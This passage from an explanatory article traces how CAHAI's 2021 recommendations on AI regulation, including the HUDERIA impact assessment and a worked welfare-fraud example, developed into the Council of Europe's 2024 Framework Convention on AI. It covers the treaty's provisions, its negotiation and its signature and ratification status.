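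Some members had argued in September that bans should not cover research and development at all. The group settled on softer wording, so CAHAI recommended making bans possible for applications but only wanted negotiators to consider this for research and development.

### A legal duty with an optional method

CAHAI called the impact assessment an element of the "overall legal framework" on AI, but wrote that the HUDERIA model need not be part of a binding instrument. The most natural reading is that states would have to require an assessment of risky systems but could choose the method. However, the assessment itself might not be mandatory. In November the Legal Frameworks Group had said that the assessment should be part of the legal *instrument*, whereas a "framework" can also include non-binding guidance, and chapter XII is in the part of the paper on possible additional instruments.

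The method largely determines what an assessment will find. One country might require assessors to consult the people affected and examine unintended uses, while another might accept a short questionnaire. In October some delegations had proposed leaving the elements of the assessment to national law, but the majority of the Policy Development Group disagreed. The majority's position has little effect if the common elements are only in a model that nobody has to follow. CAHAI's suggestion of putting some of the criteria into the treaty would have solved much of this problem while still letting states choose their own forms and procedures.

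### An illustration: flagging possible welfare fraud

Under CAHAI's proposals, the city that scored benefit claimants in the earlier example would have had a lot to do before it cut anyone's payments. The following version of the example assumes that the city's government has adopted all of the proposals, including those for the public sector in chapter XIII. The figures are invented.

In the design phase, the city defines the problem before it considers software. If most wrong payments result from a confusing form, a better form may be cheaper and safer than an AI system. Suppose the city still wants a system to flag suspicious claims. The initial review shows that the system could affect the income of thousands of people, many of them vulnerable, so the city provisionally classes it as high risk and carries out a full HUDERIA.

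The assessors identify risks to privacy, equal treatment and fair procedure, and then estimate the impact. Of 20,000 claimants, 400 are committing fraud. A system that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claimants would flag 320 fraudsters and 980 honest people, so about three in four flags would be wrong. The city can later repay money it withheld, but it cannot easily undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

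The governance step determines who is responsible for a mistake and who has the authority to stop the system. As a safeguard, the city might allow a flag only to start an inquiry by a caseworker, and continue payments until the inquiry ends. The assessors should also ask whether the system amounts to social scoring. A program that compares a claim with tax records probably does not, but one that rates people by their neighbourhood, purchases and friends comes much closer. CAHAI did not define the term, so the city would have to decide for itself what counts as social scoring.

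CAHAI also wanted public bodies to identify their data sets, document their design choices and involve both civil servants and the people affected early on. During procurement, the city reviews the applicable law and, if necessary, adapts its purchasing rules so that the system meets human rights standards. It helps to secure access for auditors in the contract, because a supplier has less reason to agree once the city has paid.

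In the development phase, the supplier keeps logs and documentation, tests the system and checks it for bias. Before this phase, no one can properly answer some of the questions in paragraph 51, such as how good the data are and how robust the system is. The HUDERIA from the design phase was therefore partly guesswork, and the city needs to update it before the system goes into use.

An independent auditor examines the system when it starts running and at regular intervals afterwards, and the city publishes the results. The city also enters the system in a public register, with its purpose, the organisations involved, basic information about the model, performance figures and the result of the HUDERIA. Claimants and caseworkers can report problems, and claimants can seek individual and collective redress. If the city later wants to use the same system for housing applications, it has to assess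 the risks again.

The register is probably the most useful of these proposals for outsiders. A claimant seldom knows that an algorithm chose their file, but a journalist or an advice centre could find the entry and ask how many flags were wrong. The register would not cover purely private uses, so the bank in the earlier example would not have to register its credit model. CAHAI also recommended audits, the publication of those audits, and performance figures only "where appropriate", and suggested that all of chapter XIII could go into a non-binding instrument.

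### HUDERIA after 2021

A much more detailed version of HUDERIA already existed when CAHAI finished its work. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had prepared it as a 355-page proposal at the Secretariat's request. David Leslie, a researcher at the institute and a member of CAHAI's bureau, presented it to the Policy Development Group in October 2021. The group took note of the proposal without adopting it and agreed that a later committee might develop its ideas.

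CAI, the successor committee, adopted the HUDERIA Methodology on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains this general guide and the first set of practical materials. The Methodology has four elements:

- a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), which takes over the role of the initial review;
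- a process for engaging stakeholders;
- a detailed risk and impact assessment;
- a mitigation plan, followed by repeated reviews.

Assessors judge each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how likely it is. CAI suggested combining these factors in a formula, a matrix or a set of rules, but did not choose a method or set a threshold for further scrutiny. It also allowed users to change the order of the elements or apply only some of them.

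The largest change in principle is that assessors using COBRA consider a system's benefits. COBRA ends with a "triage", in which they decide how much further examination the system needs and make a first judgement on whether to build or use it at all. For this they ask "zero questions" about whether its benefits outweigh its risks. They also consider whether its use is incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a large benefit should not excuse every violation.

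Weighing benefits early can protect people, because it may stop a useless system that would otherwise have gone through the whole procedure. But it also removes the separation CAHAI had wanted, so a project team may now weigh the benefits it hopes for against harms that nobody has yet examined in detail.

CAHAI wrote that stakeholder involvement "should be assured", but CAI weakened this by letting users decide whether to carry it out. CAI also addresses democracy and the rule of law more directly. Each is now one of 17 areas of concern, with its own examples of harm, such as disinformation at elections or the loss of judicial independence.

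These areas belong to the COBRA part of the HUDERIA Model, which CAI adopted on 5 November 2025 and the ministers approved on 25 February 2026. It consists mainly of questions with explanations and examples. The questions would help the city consider alternatives to AI, the different consequences of false positives and false negatives, and the risk that officials rely so heavily on a system that human oversight becomes an illusion. The area on social protection expressly includes systems that detect wrongly paid benefits, and the Model warns that mistakes in this area can be severe and often affect vulnerable people.

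The Model has taken longer than planned. It was due in 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* (2024) announcement, but the materials on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities were still due in 2026 from the CDNET, a Council of Europe body. The Council of Europe launched a HUDERIA Academy and an online platform on 16 June 2025 to help put the Methodology into practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*.

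HUDERIA remains voluntary, and parties may use another method as long as they meet the treaty's own risk management requirements. CAI wrote that HUDERIA is not an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention, and that the materials in the Model are neither minimum standards nor examples of best practice. The delegations that wanted in 2021 to leave the elements of the assessment to national law lost the vote in the working group, but they have largely got what they wanted.

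## From the paper to the 2024 Framework Convention

The Council of Europe document that brought the Elements paper to the ministers is dated 17 December 2021, and their deputies had it on the agenda for 16 February 2022. CAI also received the working groups' unpublished material, so its members could see earlier attempts at wording. CAI had already negotiated the treaty that CAHAI recommended when it adopted HUDERIA in November 2024.

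### A new committee and a new instruction

The ministers set up CAI for 2022 to 2024. They told it to take account of the Elements paper and to finish a draft by 15 November 2023, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)414* (2022), which reproduces a European Commission proposal. The terms of reference, which Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists in more detail, required the framework to be "conducive to innovation", a condition CAHAI's mandate had not contained. Only member states could vote, but the EU, the observer states and civil society groups could attend. These groups included AlgorithmWatch, Homo Digitalis and GPD, which had asked for continued access in December 2021.

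The Committee of Ministers ended Russia's membership of the Council of Europe on 16 March 2022 because of the invasion of Ukraine, which left the organisation with 46 members. CAI therefore held its first meeting, from 4 to 6 April 2022, without Russia, the most persistent objector on record in CAHAI. Other governments may have shared some of Russia's doubts.

On 30 June 2022 the ministers instructed CAI to "proceed speedily" with a binding cross-sector instrument focused on general common principles and open to non-member states. They used both "convention" and "framework convention", so they had still not decided between concrete rights and broad principles.

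### The drafts

The chair's first proposal has the same date. In some respects the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was stricter than the Elements paper:

- It applied to public and private actors alike, and excluded only national defence.
- It gave people a right to human review whether a public authority or a company made the decision, and required explanations in plain language where appropriate.
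- It required risk assessments based on a model in an appendix to the treaty, whereas CAHAI had wanted the model to be optional.
- It banned social scoring for access to essential services, and the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions. CAHAI had only said that such applications "may require particular attention".

National security appeared in this draft only as a ground for restricting particular rights, where a restriction was necessary and proportionate. CAHAI had described this approach in 2020.

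The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, no longer contained the bans or separate articles on prohibited practices or unacceptable risks. It still covered private actors and kept the right to human review. But for essential services such as housing, finance and employment, it required companies to respect human rights only "insofar as" domestic or international law already obliged them to, so a state with few such laws would have had little to enforce.

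CAI made this version public in February 2023. It published the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in July, after a first reading, and another draft in December, after a second. It finished the text at its tenth meeting, in March 2024, four months after the original deadline. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

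### The dispute over companies, security and access

The European Commission wanted above all to protect the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2022. According to EU Monitor, it saw a "very significant overlap" between the proposal and the zero draft, and asked to negotiate for the whole Union. It wanted a clause allowing EU members to apply EU law among themselves, which is now in Article 27. The AI Act covers companies as well as public bodies, so a treaty that did the same would have added little to the EU's obligations.

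Euractiv, a news site on EU politics, reported in January 2024 that the United States was trying to limit the treaty to public bodies unless a state chose to include companies. The European Commission planned to resist this and to keep the exemption for national security as narrow as possible.

A year earlier, Euractiv had reported that CAI was moving the drafting into a group reserved for potential signatories, at the request of the United States, which did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Civil society groups could still attend the plenary meetings. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) counts 68 civil society and industry representatives who took part in the negotiations "together with States", a phrase that describes the plenaries better than the drafting group. GPD noted in its *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) that it had relied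 solely on public documents, although it was an observer to CAI.

Civil society had worried about security exemptions from the start. *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI* quotes Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, who found it "particularly worrisome" that CAHAI let states decide whether to include dual-use AI. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, was more concerned about companies. In its opinion of 16 April 2024, it welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. It urged member states to apply all the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors when they ratified it.

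### How Article 3 deals with private actors

Article 3 of the Framework Convention is a compromise between these positions. It works as follows:

1. The treaty covers activities during the lifecycle of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
2. If a public authority carries out the activity, or a private actor does so on its behalf, the state has to apply the treaty.
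3. If any other private actor carries it out, the state has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose.
4. Each state has to declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will do this. It can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's principles and obligations, or take "other appropriate measures".
5. The state may change its declaration at any time, but it may not use either option to limit its existing international obligations on human rights.

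No state can opt out of addressing AI risks from companies, because Article 34 forbids all reservations except one for federal states. But the "other appropriate measures" can be very light. The Council of Europe explains in its report that states must do more than acknowledge a risk, but that they need not legislate and may use voluntary measures. CAHAI had thought voluntary codes insufficient.

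The treaty would fully cover the city that hired a firm to score benefit claimants, because the firm acts on the city's behalf. The rules for the bank that scored loan applicants would depend on the country. Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, according to the Dutch government's treaty register, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU declared that it would apply these chapters to companies by implementing the AI Act, so a bank there would follow EU rules much more detailed than the treaty.

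### What the treaty kept, weakened and dropped

The treaty covers most of the subjects on CAHAI's list, but it replaces several individual rights with duties that states can adapt to their own law.

| Subject | Elements paper (2021) | Framework Convention (2024) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private actors | General rules for public and private actors alike | Each state chooses how to deal with companies that do not act for a public authority (Article 3) | Weakened |
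| National security | Open question | States need not apply the treaty, but must respect international law (Article 3) | Weakened compared with CAHAI's 2020 study |
| Research | Freedom within limits; bans on some research to be considered | Exempt until a system is available for use, unless tests could cause interference (Article 3) | Weakened |
| Effective remedy | For decisions affecting legal rights and other significant interests | For human rights violations, where international obligations already require a remedy (Article 14) | Weakened |
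| Information about decisions | That AI played a part, and in the public sector its role | Enough to contest the decision, if the system may significantly affect human rights (Article 14) | Kept, with better content but a higher threshold |
| Notice that one is dealing with AI | Individual right | States "seek to ensure" notice where appropriate (Article 15) | Weakened |
| Choice of contact with a human | Individual right | No provision | Dropped |
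| Human review | Right in the public sector, with exceptions | An example of a safeguard in the explanatory report | Dropped from the binding text |
| Risk management | Risk classes and an impact assessment | Repeated assessment, monitoring and documentation, without fixed classes (Article 16) | Kept in part |
| Bans | Treaty should provide for the possibility; two examples | Each state assesses the need for a ban; no examples (Article 16) | Weakened |
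| National supervision | To be considered | Compulsory, with independence, powers and resources (Article 26) | Kept and strengthened |
| Committee of the Parties | To support implementation | Conference of the Parties, to which states report (Articles 23 and 24) | Kept |
| Whistle-blowers | Protection | An option in the explanatory report | Dropped from the binding text |
| Civil liability | Explore a common approach | Only a general duty to ensure accountability (Article 9) | Dropped |
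| Sandboxes | Encourage states to set them up | States "called upon" to enable them where appropriate (Article 13) | Kept |

Under Article 14, a "significant interest" is no longer enough for the loan applicant to get a remedy. There must be a violation of human rights, such as discrimination or a breach of privacy. A refusal based on a simple error in the data might not qualify.

On the other hand, Article 14 fills much of the gap CAHAI left on explanations. States must ensure that affected people receive enough information to contest a decision, not merely a notice that AI played a role. This applies only if the system made or "substantially informed" the decision, whereas CAHAI included every decision that AI informs. According to the Council of Europe, each state decides what "substantially" means. A welfare office could argue that its fraud score did not substantially inform a decision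 because it was only one document in the file.

The Convention's duty to notify people that they are dealing with a machine is also weaker but broader than the one CAHAI proposed. Article 15 covers anyone who interacts with an AI system, including users of purely conversational chatbots, which CAHAI's safeguards might have missed. States may make exceptions where the use of AI is obvious, or where notice would defeat the purpose of using it, as in some police operations.

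The treaty's provision on bans is circular. A state has to assess the need for a ban or another measure only if it already considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a government that considers no use incompatible doesn't have to assess anything. However, the treaty omits CAHAI's condition that no "equally efficient" safeguard be available, so it does less to discourage a government that wants a ban.

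The national security exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, not on who carries it out, so a company working for an intelligence service can also benefit. CAHAI had raised the question of dual-use systems. Under the explanatory report, these stay within the treaty insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security. The treaty also covers ordinary police work. Security services remain bound by the human rights treaties their states have joined, but not by the Framework Convention's own requirements on documentation, risk assessment and oversight.

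Supervision is the clearest improvement on the Elements paper. Article 26 requires every state to have at least one effective oversight mechanism, which CAHAI had only asked negotiators to consider. But although the CAHAI drafters deleted the word "functional" before "independence" in November 2021, the explanatory report restores it and expressly allows oversight functions inside government bodies. The Conference of the Parties has no fixed timetable and does not hear individual complaints. Each state must report within two years of joining on what it has done about both public authorities and companies.

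### What came from the Elements paper

According to the explanatory report, the ministers had noted the paper before they ordered the treaty. This shows that the paper was a starting point, but not that any particular article came from it. The wording of the articles is better evidence of whether they came from the paper.

The 2022 zero draft copied CAHAI's paragraph on bans almost word for word, including the "objective basis", the "careful examination" and the review procedure. It also copied the option of dealing with a human "in addition to or instead of" an AI system. CAI later removed both passages from the articles, but the explanatory report still includes the careful examination and the review procedure as advice. The report also repeats, with small changes, CAHAI's sentence on dignity as the basis of human rights and its advice that definitions be precise but abstract enough to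 still apply as technology changes.

Other similarities between the two texts may come from common sources. Transparency, accountability and non-discrimination were already standard principles in 2021, and CAI also took into account the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the AI Act. The treaty's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, which revised it in November 2023. Using the OECD's definition follows CAHAI's advice to use compatible definitions. The treaty defines none of the other five terms on CAHAI's list. Its exclusion of defence comes from the Council of Europe's Statute, on which CAHAI had also relied.

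The short-lived ban on social scoring drew on two texts. Its reference to essential services matches the Elements paper, and its conditions about unrelated social contexts and disproportionate treatment closely follow the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Some other passages in the drafts may come from CAHAI's model provisions, but outsiders cannot check this because the provisions are unpublished.

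### Few obligations, more members

Critics argue that a state can join the treaty without changing much, and the explanatory report supports this view. No provision is meant to create new human rights, and states may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can be enough. Measures can also be guidance or other non-binding steps. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by CAIDP, which was an observer to CAI, describes the unequal treatment of companies as a potentially significant loophole. The criticism is most convincing on this point, since private companies develop and operate many of the systems that affect people's lives. It is less convincing on oversight and reporting, where states have less choice about whether to act.

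Defenders of the convention can reply that fewer states would have joined a stricter treaty. CAHAI had wanted states outside Europe to join. Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations, and five have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Given its reported position, the United States probably would not have signed a text that applied every obligation to companies. There is less reason to think the other four would have refused. The declarations also make each state's choice public, and the drafters expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach over time. However, states are not obliged to do so, and they may also amend their declarations in the opposite direction.

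This defence depends on states joining the treaty, since a signature alone does not bind a state to apply it. Membership is also harder to widen than CAHAI had hoped. States that did not take part in the negotiations can join only after the treaty enters into force, and they need an invitation and the unanimous consent of the existing Parties.

### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty was not yet in force in October 2026. The Dutch government's treaty register then listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Ten of them, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, had signed on the day the treaty opened for signature. The most recent were North Macedonia in May 2026 and Albania in June. No EU member state had signed separately.

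Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Four more are needed, and the three required from member states will most likely come from the 15 that have signed. Three months must then pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if the remaining ratifications all arrived in December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

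Among the signatories, only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had declarations in the register on private actors. The others can still submit one when they ratify. Until they do, nobody can tell how many will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies.
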